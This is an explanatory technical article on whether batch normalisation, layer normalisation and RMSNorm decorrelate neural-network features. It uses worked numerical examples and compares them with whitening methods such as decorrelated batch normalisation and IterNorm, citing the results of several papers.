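# Batch normalisation and layer normalisation: whether they decorrelate features and remove structure from neural representations

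## What normalisation layers compute, and what "decorrelate" can mean

A normalisation layer re-centres and rescales the numbers flowing through a neural network, so that they stay in a workable range as the network gets deeper and as its weights change during training. The two best-known kinds are batch normalisation and layer normalisation. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the first and reported that it let an image classifier reach the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. It is still standard in convolutional networks, a common design for images, according to IEEE's *Batch normalization*. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced the second, which became part of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Many of these models use RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalisation that needs less computation.

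Batch normalisation and layer normalisation are both reputed to decorrelate a network's features and remove bias from them. If they do, this matters for interpretability research, which examines a trained network's internal numbers to work out what it represents. Researchers ask which neurons are active together, which direction in the space of activations corresponds to which property, and how close together two inputs lie. A layer that erased such patterns would leave researchers with less information or mislead them. But "decorrelate" can mean several different things, and the two layers do different arithmetic, so this section begins with the arithmetic.

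### One table, three formulas

For each input, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, the activation vector. One entry of the list is a coordinate, also known as a neuron or unit. A language model has one activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Stack the vectors of several inputs and they form a table with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate. Here is a small one:

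| Input | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 0 |

B is exactly twice A, and C is A with 4 added to every entry. D has no such relation to the others.

Write $x_{ij}$ for the entry in row $i$ and column $j$, with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Batch normalisation works down the columns. For each coordinate it takes the mean and variance over a minibatch, the group of examples that one training step processes together:

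$$\mu_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_{ij},\qquad \sigma_j^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_{ij}-\mu_j)^2,\qquad \mathrm{BN}(x_{ij})=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_j$$

The fraction standardises its input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns the gain $\gamma_j$ and bias $\beta_j$, which we can leave at 1 and 0 for now.

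Layer normalisation uses the same formula as batch normalisation, but computes the mean and variance along a row, over the coordinates of a single input. Ba and colleagues describe this as transposing batch normalisation.

$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_{ij},\qquad \sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_{ij}-\mu_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{LN}(x_{ij})=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_j$$

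RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, also works along the row but drops the mean. It divides by the root mean square and has a gain but no bias of its own:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_{ij})=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_{ij}}{\mathrm{RMS}_i},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_{ij}^2}$$

Take the first entry of the table. Its column, 2, 4, 6, 8, has mean 5 and variance 5, so batch normalisation sends the 2 to $-3/\sqrt5\approx-1.34$. Its row, 2, 1, 3, has mean 2, so layer normalisation sends the same 2 to 0. The root mean square of that row is $\sqrt{14/3}\approx2.16$, and RMSNorm gives 0.93. The whole table comes out like this:

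| Input | Batch normalisation | Layer normalisation | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1.34, −1.26, −0.37) | (0, −1.22, 1.22) | (0.93, 0.46, 1.39) |
| B | (−0.45, −0.63, 0.73) | (0, −1.22, 1.22) | (0.93, 0.46, 1.39) |
| C | (0.45, 1.26, 1.10) | (0, −1.22, 1.22) | (0.99, 0.83, 1.16) |
| D | (1.34, 0.63, −1.46) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | (1.55, 0.77, 0) |

Batch normalisation keeps the four inputs distinct but discards the scale and offset of each column. *Normalization Layers*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the same four values and points out that 20, 40, 60, 80 and 102, 104, 106, 108 would both give the same output as 2, 4, 6, 8. Layer normalisation discards the scale and offset of each row, so it maps A, B and C to the same vector. RMSNorm discards only the scale of each row, so it maps A and B to the same vector and C to a different one.

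Zhang and Sennrich hypothesised that layer normalisation succeeds because of rescaling, not re-centring, so their RMSNorm does not subtract the row mean. Their networks did about as well without this step. A recurrent translation model with RMSNorm got BLEU scores (a measure of translation quality) of 22.4 and 23.7 on two test sets, against 22.6 and 23.6 with layer normalisation. Across their models, RMSNorm cut running time by 7% to 64%.

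### Gain, bias and the end of training

Gains start at 1 and biases at 0, so a new layer only standardises, but training can change them to any value. In batch normalisation, they can undo the standardisation completely. For example, a gain of 2.24 and a bias of 5 turn the first column back into 2, 4, 6, 8, which is why Dive into Deep Learning holds that the layer does not reduce the network's expressive power. "Zero mean and unit variance" therefore describes the values just after standardisation, but not necessarily the layer's output.

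No gain and bias can do this for layer normalisation, because the mean and standard deviation it removes differ from row to row, while every row shares the same gain and bias. Once layer normalisation has mapped A, B and C to the same vector, they stay identical under any gain and bias. Ba and colleagues make the related point that batch normalisation with fixed statistics only reparameterises the original network, whereas layer normalisation does not.

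The end of training also separates the two. While a network with batch normalisation trains, the vector for one input depends on the other inputs in the minibatch. In the extreme case of a fully connected layer and a minibatch of one, every entry equals its own mean, and the layer outputs its bias whatever the input was. A deployed model needs an answer that depends only on the question. So during training the layer keeps running averages of its column means and variances, and at inference it uses those averages, now frozen, in place of the minibatch statistics. Writing them as $\hat\mu_j$ and $\hat\sigma_j^2$, the layer becomes

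$$\mathrm{BN}(x_{ij})=a_j x_{ij}+b_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\gamma_j}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_j^2+\epsilon}},\qquad b_j=\beta_j-a_j\hat\mu_j$$

At inference, batch normalisation is a fixed affine map that multiplies each coordinate by one constant and adds another. An engineer can fold both constants into the preceding linear layer and delete the batch normalisation layer without changing any output. If no gain is zero, the map is invertible and so destroys no information about the input.

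Layer normalisation computes a new mean and standard deviation for every input, both in training and in use. Suppose batch normalisation's frozen averages are the column statistics of the table, and a fifth input arrives, (16, 8, 0), which is twice D. Batch normalisation returns (4.92, 3.16, −1.46), well outside the range of the original four. Layer normalisation returns (1.22, 0, −1.22), the same output as for D. Layer normalisation is therefore not an affine map, because an affine map that gave every vector the same output as its positive multiples would have to give all vectors the same output.

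Frozen averages can also be wrong. In the textbook's set-up, they trail the current weights by roughly ten minibatches. With a constant learning rate, its small image network could lose 10 percentage points of accuracy or more in inference mode on single passes through the data. Even zero mean for each coordinate holds at inference only as far as the averages fit the data.

### Where the layers sit

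In a convolutional network, batch normalisation usually comes between a convolution and the nonlinearity. It treats each channel (the output of one filter, slid across the image) as a coordinate and computes its mean and variance over all examples in the batch and all positions. Each row of the table is then one position in one image. With 128 images and feature maps of 28 by 28, each channel's mean is taken over 100,352 numbers. Activations read after the nonlinearity are no longer standardised. ReLU, for example, sets negative values to zero, which would turn the standardised first column into 0, 0, 0.45, 1.34, with a mean of 0.45.

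A transformer alternates two kinds of sublayer, attention (which moves information between tokens) and a feed-forward network (which works on each token alone). Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) distinguishes two placements. The original transformer normalised after each addition, a scheme known as post-norm. Later implementations moved the layer inside the branch, in front of the sublayer, and added one more normalisation at the very end. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream and $F_\ell$ for a sublayer, this pre-norm arrangement is

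$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell))$$

The layer thus normalises a copy, and whatever it removes from the copy is still in the stream. Every sublayer, and the final output step, receives the stream only through a normalisation. A researcher who records the stream can therefore measure the length of $h_\ell$, even though no single sublayer has direct access to it. The length also changes with depth. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) derives that at the start of training the scale of the hidden states grows linearly with depth under pre-norm and stays constant under post-norm.

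Current models differ in which normalisation formula they use and where they apply it. Raschka, who writes explanatory notes on language-model architectures, calls RMSNorm a common default in decoder-only models (the kind that generate text one token at a time) and highlights OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 as departing from plain pre-norm. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that applies RMSNorm before and after every sublayer and again before the output. *LayerRoPE* (2026) examines 16 pre-trained language models, which include examples of pre-norm, post-norm and normalisation on both sides. A finding about "layer normalisation in transformers" may well not carry over from one of these designs to another.

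### Covariance, correlation, whitening and the Gram matrix

Covariance measures whether two columns of the table rise and fall together. For coordinates $j$ and $k$ it is the average product of their deviations:

$$C_{jk}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_{ij}-\mu_j)(x_{ik}-\mu_k)$$

Correlation is covariance divided by the two coordinates' standard deviations, $r_{jk}=C_{jk}/(\sigma_j\sigma_k)$, and lies between −1 and 1. In the example, coordinates 1 and 2 have covariance 3 and correlation 0.85.

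Whitening is a linear map after which every coordinate has variance 1 and every pair of coordinates has correlation 0. In *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2020) distinguish it from several related operations. Centring subtracts the column means, scaling divides each column by its size, and standardising does both. Decorrelating multiplies the activation vector by a matrix built from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, so each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. Whitening decorrelates and then rescales. It is not unique, because white data stay white under any rotation. Huang and colleagues add that whitened data have a spherical Gaussian distribution, but this is true only if the data were Gaussian to begin with, since whitening guarantees only the variances and correlations.

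The Gram matrix compares rows. It has a row and column for each input, whereas a covariance matrix has a row and column for each coordinate. The Gram matrix's entry for inputs A and D is their inner product, $2\cdot8+1\cdot4+3\cdot0=20$. Dividing this by the two vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, 0.60.

### Where the claim comes from

Ioffe and Szegedy considered whitening the inputs to every layer, because earlier work had found that networks train faster on whitened inputs. But whitening every layer at each training step takes a lot of computation, and the operation is not differentiable everywhere, which complicates training by gradients. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, explain that exact whitening requires repeatedly inverting a $d\times d$ matrix at every layer and backpropagating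 through the inversion. Ioffe and Szegedy instead standardised each coordinate separately, and noted that this speeds up training even when the coordinates stay correlated.

Later accounts have sometimes described whitening, the 2015 paper's ideal, as the method it used. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), for example, summarises the 2015 argument as relying on a technique that forces the inputs of each layer to be whitened. Batch normalisation normalises each coordinate separately, so it cannot whiten in general. Researchers later built layers that do whiten, such as the one in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (2018).

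Later work has also challenged the 2015 paper's explanation of why batch normalisation works. Ioffe and Szegedy held that it reduces "internal covariate shift", the way each layer's inputs keep changing as earlier layers learn. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after the batch normalisation layers, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The noisy network's layers had less stable inputs than those of a network without normalisation, yet it trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalised network. They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss surface smoother, so that gradients stay reliable over longer steps. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still lists reduced covariate shift among the benefits of layer normalisation, while *Dive into Deep Learning*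 treats the full explanation as open. Under either explanation, the faster training is not evidence that batch normalisation decorrelates features.

### Three claims under one word

In the statistical sense, to "decorrelate" features is to transform the columns so that coordinates that used to vary together no longer do. Whitening does this by definition. Batch normalisation leaves the example's correlation of 0.85 unchanged. Layer normalisation raises it to 1, but only because it reduces the four inputs to two distinct points, and any two coordinates that both differ between two points are perfectly correlated (positively or negatively).

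Some authors use "decorrelate" to mean that the rows, which represent different inputs, become dissimilar. Daneshmand and colleagues prove a result of this kind for deep random networks with batch normalisation. They explicitly distinguish the matrix of inner products between samples from the covariance matrix of features, but they also describe hidden representations as becoming "correlated" as depth increases, meaning that the vectors for different inputs align. A reader could easily mistake this for a claim about correlation between neurons.

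One of these properties can change without the other. In the example, batch normalisation changes the cosine between A and D from 0.60 to −0.53 but leaves every correlation between coordinates the same. The numbers of inputs and coordinates also limit which property can hold. Four inputs with 1,000 coordinates can have mutually orthogonal vectors, but four points span at most three dimensions around their mean, so many of the coordinates must still be correlated. With 1,000 inputs and four coordinates, the coordinates can be exactly uncorrelated, but at most four non-zero input vectors can be mutually orthogonal.

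"De-biasing" is the claim that a normalisation layer removes a shared mean. It is unrelated to social bias and has little to do with the learned bias $\beta$, except that $\beta$ can add an offset back. Removing the mean can account for much of the apparent decorrelation of inputs. Subtracting the column means alone moves the cosine between A and D from 0.60 to −0.37, and rescaling the columns then lowers it to −0.53. Mean removal cannot explain all of the decorrelation, since Daneshmand and colleagues get their result with a version of batch normalisation that omits the mean subtraction.

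The methods also differ in which mean they subtract, if any. Batch normalisation subtracts the average activation vector, which is (5, 3, 4) in the example. Layer normalisation subtracts from each vector its own average over coordinates, which removes only the component along the uniform direction (1, 1, 1). Its output in the example still has column means of 0.31, −0.92 and 0.61, so the inputs still share an offset. RMSNorm subtracts nothing. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) studies how activation functions with mostly positive outputs push weights in a negative direction during training. It argues that mean-centring suppresses this drift as a side effect, and predicts that the drift will occur wherever designers have switched to RMSNorm.

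### What could be lost

Interpretability methods read several kinds of structure from activation vectors, and a normalisation layer might disturb one and leave the next alone:

- correlations between coordinates, which show up when researchers group neurons that respond to the same inputs;
- similarity between inputs, as angles or as distances;
- means, both the average vector over many inputs and the average of one vector over its coordinates;
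- length, which could record how strongly a property is present (B might be a more intense A);
- alignment with single neurons, meaning whether a property has a coordinate to itself or is spread over many;
- the relative scale of coordinates, which the learned gains can stretch or shrink.

Most of these methods use directions in activation space. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activation vectors to find a direction that separates inputs with a property from inputs without it. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each vector from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. For both methods, deleting information is a more serious problem than re-expressing it. No probe, however powerful, can tell A from B after layer normalisation. After batch normalisation at inference, a linear probe can recover everything it could before, provided no gain is zero, but its weights must change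 to match the new scales.

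## Correlations between features under batch normalisation and whitening

Batch normalisation left the correlation of 0.85 in the example table unchanged, and it would do the same with any other table. The reason is that it only rescales and shifts each coordinate: $y_{ij}=a_jx_{ij}+b_j$. The added constant moves the mean by as much as it moves every entry, and so drops out of the deviations: $y_{ij}-\bar y_j=a_j(x_{ij}-\mu_j)$. The multipliers scale the covariance of coordinates $j$ and $k$ by $a_ja_k$, and their standard deviations by $|a_j|$ and $|a_k|$. The new correlation is therefore

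$$r'_{jk}=\frac{a_ja_k\,C_{jk}}{|a_j|\sigma_j\,|a_k|\sigma_k}=\mathrm{sign}(a_ja_k)\,r_{jk}$$

Standardisation multiplies each coordinate by $1/\sqrt{\sigma_j^2+\epsilon}$, which is positive, so every correlation stays the same. However, a negative learned gain flips the sign of a coordinate's correlations, and a zero gain makes the coordinate constant, which leaves its correlations undefined. At inference the constants are frozen, so the result holds for any set of inputs. During training it holds within each minibatch, but correlations pooled over many minibatches can shift slightly because each minibatch has its own mean and standard deviation.

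The proof also applies only before the next nonlinearity. All entries of coordinates 1 and 2 in the example are positive, so ReLU applied to the raw table would leave them unchanged. After batch normalisation, half of those entries are negative, ReLU sets them to zero, and the correlation falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A learned bias of 2 would make every entry positive again and restore the correlation to 0.85. Batch normalisation can change correlations measured after the nonlinearity by moving the data relative to ReLU's threshold, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the data and the learned biases.

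### Correlation and condition number

Batch normalisation changes the covariance matrix, which can help training. If two coordinates have variances 4 and 9 and covariance 3, their standard deviations are 2 and 3, so their correlation is 3/(2 × 3) = 0.5. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated.

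| Data | Covariance matrix | Correlation | Eigenvalues | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | [[4, 3], [3, 9]] | 0.5 | 10.41 and 2.59 | 4.0 |
| Standardised | [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] | 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 3 |
| Whitened | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The last column is the condition number. Gradient descent moves quickly along axes with a large eigenvalue and slowly along the others, so a high condition number means slow training. Ye, Evanusa and colleagues (2019) prove in *Network Deconvolution* that, in linear regression with a squared-error loss, gradient descent reaches the optimum in a single step if the inputs are standardised and uncorrelated. Standardisation alone lowers the condition number only from 4.0 to 3 in this example.

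How much batch normalisation improves conditioning depends on the correlation it leaves in place. For two standardised coordinates, the condition number of the covariance matrix is $(1+|r|)/(1-|r|)$, which is 3 at a correlation of 0.5 but 199 at 0.99. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* notes, in arguing for whitening, that standardising activations hardly improves their conditioning when they are almost perfectly correlated.

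### The mean becomes a parameter

The learned gain and bias can undo the standardisation, as the first column of the example table showed. Over a minibatch, each coordinate leaves the layer with a mean of $\beta_j$ and, if we ignore $\epsilon$, a standard deviation of $|\gamma_j|$. Training can set that mean to the original $\mu_j$ or any other value.

Ioffe and Szegedy placed batch normalisation directly after a linear map $Wu+b$ and dropped the bias $b$, since subtracting the mean cancels it. The layer's learned bias $\beta$ takes over its role. The mean of a neuron's input would otherwise depend on the weights of all the earlier layers, but with batch normalisation it is set by $\beta$ alone. This makes the mean easier to control but does not remove it, so an offset in the layer's output is something the network learned.

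### A layer that does decorrelate

Besides the amount of computation and differentiability, Ioffe and Szegedy had a statistical reason for not whitening the coordinates jointly. A minibatch often has fewer examples than the layer has coordinates, which makes its covariance matrix singular. The data then don't vary at all in some directions, and no rescaling can give those directions a variance of 1.

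*Decorrelated Batch Normalization* took up the problem three years later. Its layer processes each minibatch in five steps:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activation vectors, and add a small constant to the diagonal so that $\Sigma$ has an inverse.
2. Factor the matrix as $\Sigma=D\Lambda D^\top$. The columns of $D$ are the principal axes, and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds the variances along them.
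3. Subtract the mean and multiply by $D^\top$. This expresses each vector in the principal axes, where the coordinates are uncorrelated.
4. Divide each new coordinate by its standard deviation. The data are now white.
5. Multiply by $D$ to rotate back to the original axes.

In one line, this is

$$\hat x=D\Lambda^{-1/2}D^\top(x-\mu)$$

During training, gradients pass through all five steps, including the factorisation, which is differentiable. The layer can then apply a learned gain and bias, as in batch normalisation. It keeps running averages of the mean and the whitening matrix for inference.

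Whitening that stops after step 4 is PCA whitening, and whitening with step 5 is ZCA whitening. Both whiten the data, but the network does not train properly without step 5. PCA whitening has to order the principal axes, usually from largest variance to smallest. Suppose that the variances along two axes are 1.1 and 1.0 in one minibatch, and 1.0 and 1.1 in the next. A vector that lies one unit along the first axis becomes (0.95, 0) in the first minibatch and (0, 1) in the second. The same input now activates a different coordinate, so the next layer applies the wrong weights to it. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* calls this stochastic axis swapping. Rotating back in step 5 prevents it, because $D\Lambda^{-1/2}D^\top$ is the same matrix whatever order the axes come in. The vector then becomes (0.95, 0) in the first minibatch and (1, 0) in the second.

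The paper tested both versions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using fully connected networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. With PCA whitening, the four-layer network did about as well as random guessing and worse than a network with no normalisation. With ZCA whitening, it trained much better than either. Every training step used the whole dataset, so random sampling of minibatches cannot have caused the failure. If axis swapping was the cause, changes in the weights alone must have reordered the axes.

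The choice of rotation also matters to anyone who reads individual neurons. Of all whitening maps, ZCA whitening moves the data least, measured by squared distance. In the two-coordinate example above, after centring, it gives $0.56x_1-0.12x_2$ and $0.37x_2-0.12x_1$. Each new coordinate is still mostly the old one, minus a correction for what it shared with its neighbour. PCA whitening would replace both with mixtures. (A later method, concept whitening, picks the rotation so that chosen axes match named concepts.)

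The layer's remaining weakness is its estimate of $\Sigma$. With 512 coordinates, the covariance matrix has more than 130,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from one minibatch. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* therefore splits the coordinates into groups, typically of 16, and whitens each group separately, which leaves correlations between coordinates in different groups. With groups of one, the method reduces to batch normalisation. On a face-recognition task with 128 neurons per layer, groups of 1 and groups of 128 both trained noticeably more slowly than groups of 16.

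On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the layer cut the test error of a convolutional network by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points relative to batch normalisation in four set-ups. Each training epoch took 467 seconds with the layer, in an implementation that the paper describes as unoptimised, and 164 seconds with batch normalisation.

### Cheaper approximations

Most of that extra time goes into the eigenvalue factorisation, which graphics processors handle poorly. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, avoid it with a method known as IterNorm, which approaches the ZCA matrix through repeated matrix multiplication. They divide $\Sigma$ by its trace (the sum of the variances) to get $\Sigma_N$, start from the identity matrix $P_0=I$, and repeat Newton's iteration $T$ times:

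$$P_k=\tfrac12\left(3P_{k-1}-P_{k-1}^3\Sigma_N\right),\qquad \Sigma^{-1/2}\approx \frac{P_T}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}}$$

The iteration converges faster along axes with large variance. If $q$ is the variance along an axis after some number of iterations, the next iteration changes it to $q(3-q)^2/4$. The starting value of $q$ is the axis's share of the total variance. In the two-coordinate example, the smaller axis starts at 0.20 and goes to 0.39, 0.67, 0.91, 0.99 and 1.00, so five iterations whiten the data almost perfectly. An axis that starts with a thousandth of the total variance reaches only 0.06 after five iterations. A layer with hundreds of coordinates will have many such axes, so five iterations of IterNorm whiten the high-variance axes but leave the low-variance ones mostly unwhitened.

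This incomplete whitening seems to be an advantage. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues tried 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7 iterations. Training was worst with 0 and 7, and 7 gave clearly worse test error. Their explanation is that weak axes are hard to estimate from a minibatch, so stretching them to full size makes the output for one input depend heavily on the other inputs in its minibatch. They measured this dependence, a form of noise, on simulated data and found that exact whitening had a perfect condition number of 1 but much more noise, especially in high dimensions. *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional Unit Optimization* (2021) agrees that the number of iterations and the group size control the trade-off between whitening and noise, and adds that the best balance is difficult to find.

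IterNorm is also much faster than the exact method. For a layer with 64 channels, a forward and backward pass took 7.4 milliseconds with five iterations of IterNorm and 15.9 milliseconds with the exact method. An optimised convolution took 5.7 milliseconds. At inference, an engineer can merge the whitening into a neighbouring convolution, as with batch normalisation.

Both methods treat a convolutional layer as a table with one column per channel. But a 3-by-3 filter takes input from nine neighbouring positions in every channel, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are very similar. In the first layer of a network that takes colour images, each filter has 27 inputs, and Ye and colleagues observed that the correlations between pixels were stronger than those between colour channels. Their method, network deconvolution, whitens the whole patch, which removes correlations between positions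 as well as between channels. It uses an iteration similar to IterNorm's, usually with about five steps, works on blocks of 64 channels, and estimates the covariance from a subsample of positions. Like the other two methods, it reduces to batch normalisation in a special case, here a 1-by-1 patch and blocks of one channel.

Ye and colleagues removed every batch normalisation layer from ten architectures and put deconvolution before each convolution and fully connected layer. On CIFAR-10, all ten were more accurate after 100 epochs than with batch normalisation, by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Twenty epochs with deconvolution gave results comparable to 100 with batch normalisation. A direct implementation was slow, but they report that with the subsampling and other shortcuts, training speed was similar to that of batch normalisation on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in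 1,000 classes.

Results on ImageNet give a rough comparison of the three methods. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are standard image classifiers with 18 and 50 layers. The baselines differ because each team trained its own.

| Method | Network | Where it replaces or joins batch normalisation | Error, batch normalisation | Error, with decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decorrelated batch normalisation | ResNet-18 | One layer near the input | 30.21% | 29.87% |
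| Decorrelated batch normalisation | ResNet-50 | One layer near the input | 24.87% | 24.29% |
| IterNorm | ResNet-18 | One layer near the input | 29.76% | 29.34% |
| IterNorm | ResNet-18 | Every layer | 29.76% | 29.30% |
| IterNorm | ResNet-18 | Near the input and before the classifier | 29.76% | 28.86% |
| IterNorm | ResNet-50 | Near the input and before the classifier | 23.95% | 22.91% |
| Network deconvolution | ResNet-18 | Every layer | 30.24% | 28.76% |

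The gains are modest, and more decorrelation does not always increase them. In ResNet-18, using IterNorm in every layer did no better than using a single IterNorm layer near the input. Adding a second IterNorm layer just before the classifier did better than either.

These experiments are also evidence about whether batch normalisation decorrelates features indirectly, by steering training towards uncorrelated neurons. If the coordinates entering a layer were already uncorrelated, $\Sigma$ would be diagonal and ZCA whitening would be the same operation as standardisation, so swapping one for the other would change nothing. The swap did change the results, which implies that the networks still had correlated coordinates.

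### Collapse in self-supervised learning

A more direct demonstration comes from self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without labels. In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a very simple version. They made two random variations of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trained an encoder to minimise the squared distance between its outputs for the two variations.

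A network can satisfy this objective perfectly by giving every image the same output, which Hua and colleagues call complete collapse. In a less obvious failure, dimensional collapse, outputs differ between images but all lie on a line or in another low-dimensional space. Hua and colleagues trained encoders with 128 output coordinates on CIFAR-10 and varied only the last layer. To judge what each encoder had learned, they trained a linear probe on activations from earlier in the network.

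| Last layer | Average standard deviation | Average correlation (absolute value) | Training loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 35.44% |
| Batch normalisation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 | 70.85% |
| Decorrelated batch normalisation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 | 84.41% |

Without normalisation, the outputs collapsed to a point. Batch normalisation prevents this because it gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 1, which a constant coordinate cannot have. But it still allows all 128 coordinates to carry the same signal, and the training objective pushed them towards this, with an average correlation of 0.99. Whitening prevents this too, and it raised the probe's accuracy by another 13.6 points. In a version with only two output coordinates, where the collapse can be plotted directly, accuracy was 28.56% without normalisation, 69.52% with batch normalisation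 and 72.45% with whitening. Decorrelation therefore helped much more with 128 coordinates than with two.

The average correlation of 0.99, measured at the output of a batch normalisation layer in a trained network, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that batch normalisation decorrelates features. It is an extreme case, because this objective rewards redundancy in a way that an ordinary classification loss does not.

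To prevent even complete collapse with batch normalisation, Hua and colleagues had to leave out its learned gain and bias. With them, accuracy fell to 10%, chance level for ten classes, because a gain can shrink to zero and make the output constant again. A large $\epsilon$ of 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering accuracy to 34.47%, because the output variance is then $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\epsilon)$, which goes to zero along with $\sigma^2$. Batch normalisation in the hidden layers just before the output did not prevent collapse in the two-coordinate experiment.

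Here too, full whitening requires each minibatch to contain at least one more example than there are coordinates. Splitting the coordinates into fixed groups lowers this minimum but allows correlations between groups to remain. Hua and colleagues therefore shuffled the coordinates at random before each grouping, so that over time every coordinate shares a group with every other. With shuffling, probe accuracy rose from 86.32% to 89.50% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.49% to 62.95% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, their method reached 65.18%, below the 67% to 69% of the best methods they list. Decorrelation can prevent collapse without the special mechanisms those methods use, but it does not provide all their benefits.

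### When whitening hides information from learning

Whitening is an invertible linear map as long as the covariance matrix is not singular, so it should not remove any information that a linear probe could find. But *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) shows that whitening a dataset before training can make a network generalise worse, or not at all, because gradient descent cannot use the information even though it is still in the data.

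Their argument applies to any network whose first layer is fully connected and starts with random weights that favour no direction. Let $X$ be the data table, with $N$ rows for the examples and $d$ columns for the coordinates, and let $Z=XW$ be the activations of the first layer. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes them to

$$Z_{\text{new}}=Z-\eta\,XX^\top\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}$$

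The data enter only through $XX^\top$, the Gram matrix $K$ of inner products between examples. The starting activations also depend only on $K$, because the starting weights favour no direction, so rotating all the data makes no difference. Everything the network learns from the inputs therefore comes from $K$, which measures only how similar the examples are to each other, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

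Whitening works on the columns, but it also changes $K$, because $XX^\top$ and $X^\top X$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues and whitening sets them all to 1 (Wadia and colleagues do not subtract the mean). The consequences depend on how $N$ compares with $d$.

If $N\le d$, the Gram matrix becomes the identity, so all the examples are orthogonal to each other. A picture of a cat is then no more similar to another picture of a cat than to a picture of a truck. If the whitening map is computed from the training and test examples together, test predictions contain no information about the correct labels. If it is computed from the training examples alone, the network can still interpolate, because a test example may resemble some training examples more than others. However, the weights after the first layer still gain no information from the training inputs.

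If $N>d$, some information survives whitening. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to describe everything in the data that can affect the predictions. The count is $Nd-(d^2-d)/2$ for raw data and at most $(N-d)d$ for whitened data. With 1,000 coordinates and 1,100 examples, it falls from 600,500 to 100,000 or less. With 100,000 examples, it falls by about half a per cent. They therefore expect whitening to do little harm when there are far more examples than coordinates.

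In the experiments, linear models and small fully connected networks trained on fully whitened CIFAR-10 images scored at chance when there were fewer examples than coordinates, as the theorem predicts. But the harm faded more slowly than expected as the number of examples grew. Fully connected networks were still about 20% less accurate with ten times as many examples as coordinates. A convolutional network, to which the theorem does not apply, also did worse on whitened images.

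In a linear model trained by gradient descent, the error along a principal axis with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the model learns the axes with the most variance first. In many datasets, those axes carry the signal and the low-variance axes carry mostly noise, so a model that stops training early has learned the signal and skipped the noise. Whitening makes all the eigenvalues equal, which speeds up training but makes the model learn signal and noise at the same rate. On whitened CIFAR-10 images, the fully connected networks needed up to a hundred times fewer epochs to reach a fixed training accuracy. The same concern about losing the useful order applies when researchers whiten activations before training a sparse autoencoder on them.

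These results do not contradict the gains from decorrelating layers, because the conditions differ. Decorrelated batch normalisation counts every position of every image as an example. In a first layer with 256 images of 32 by 32 pixels, it therefore has 262,144 rows from which to whiten each group of 16 coordinates, although neighbouring positions are far from independent. IterNorm barely changes the weak axes. When Huang and colleagues whitened exactly in an MNIST test, using all 60,000 examples at once for layers of 100 neurons, test performance suffered. They suspected that exact whitening had amplified noise along the weak axes, which fits the linear model.

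Wadia and colleagues left the effect of batch normalisation as an open question. Part of the answer is that standardisation removes differences in variance between coordinates but keeps the differences between principal axes that come from correlation. In the two-coordinate example, the stronger axis still has three times the variance of the weaker one, so a linear model would learn along the stronger axis first.

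### Correlations in trained networks

The invariance proof covers only one layer's arithmetic. Training with batch normalisation could still give a network different weights, which could make its neurons more or less correlated than those of a network trained without it. Settling this would require measuring correlations in matched pairs of networks, trained with and without batch normalisation. Three studies from 2025 come close to making this comparison, but none does.

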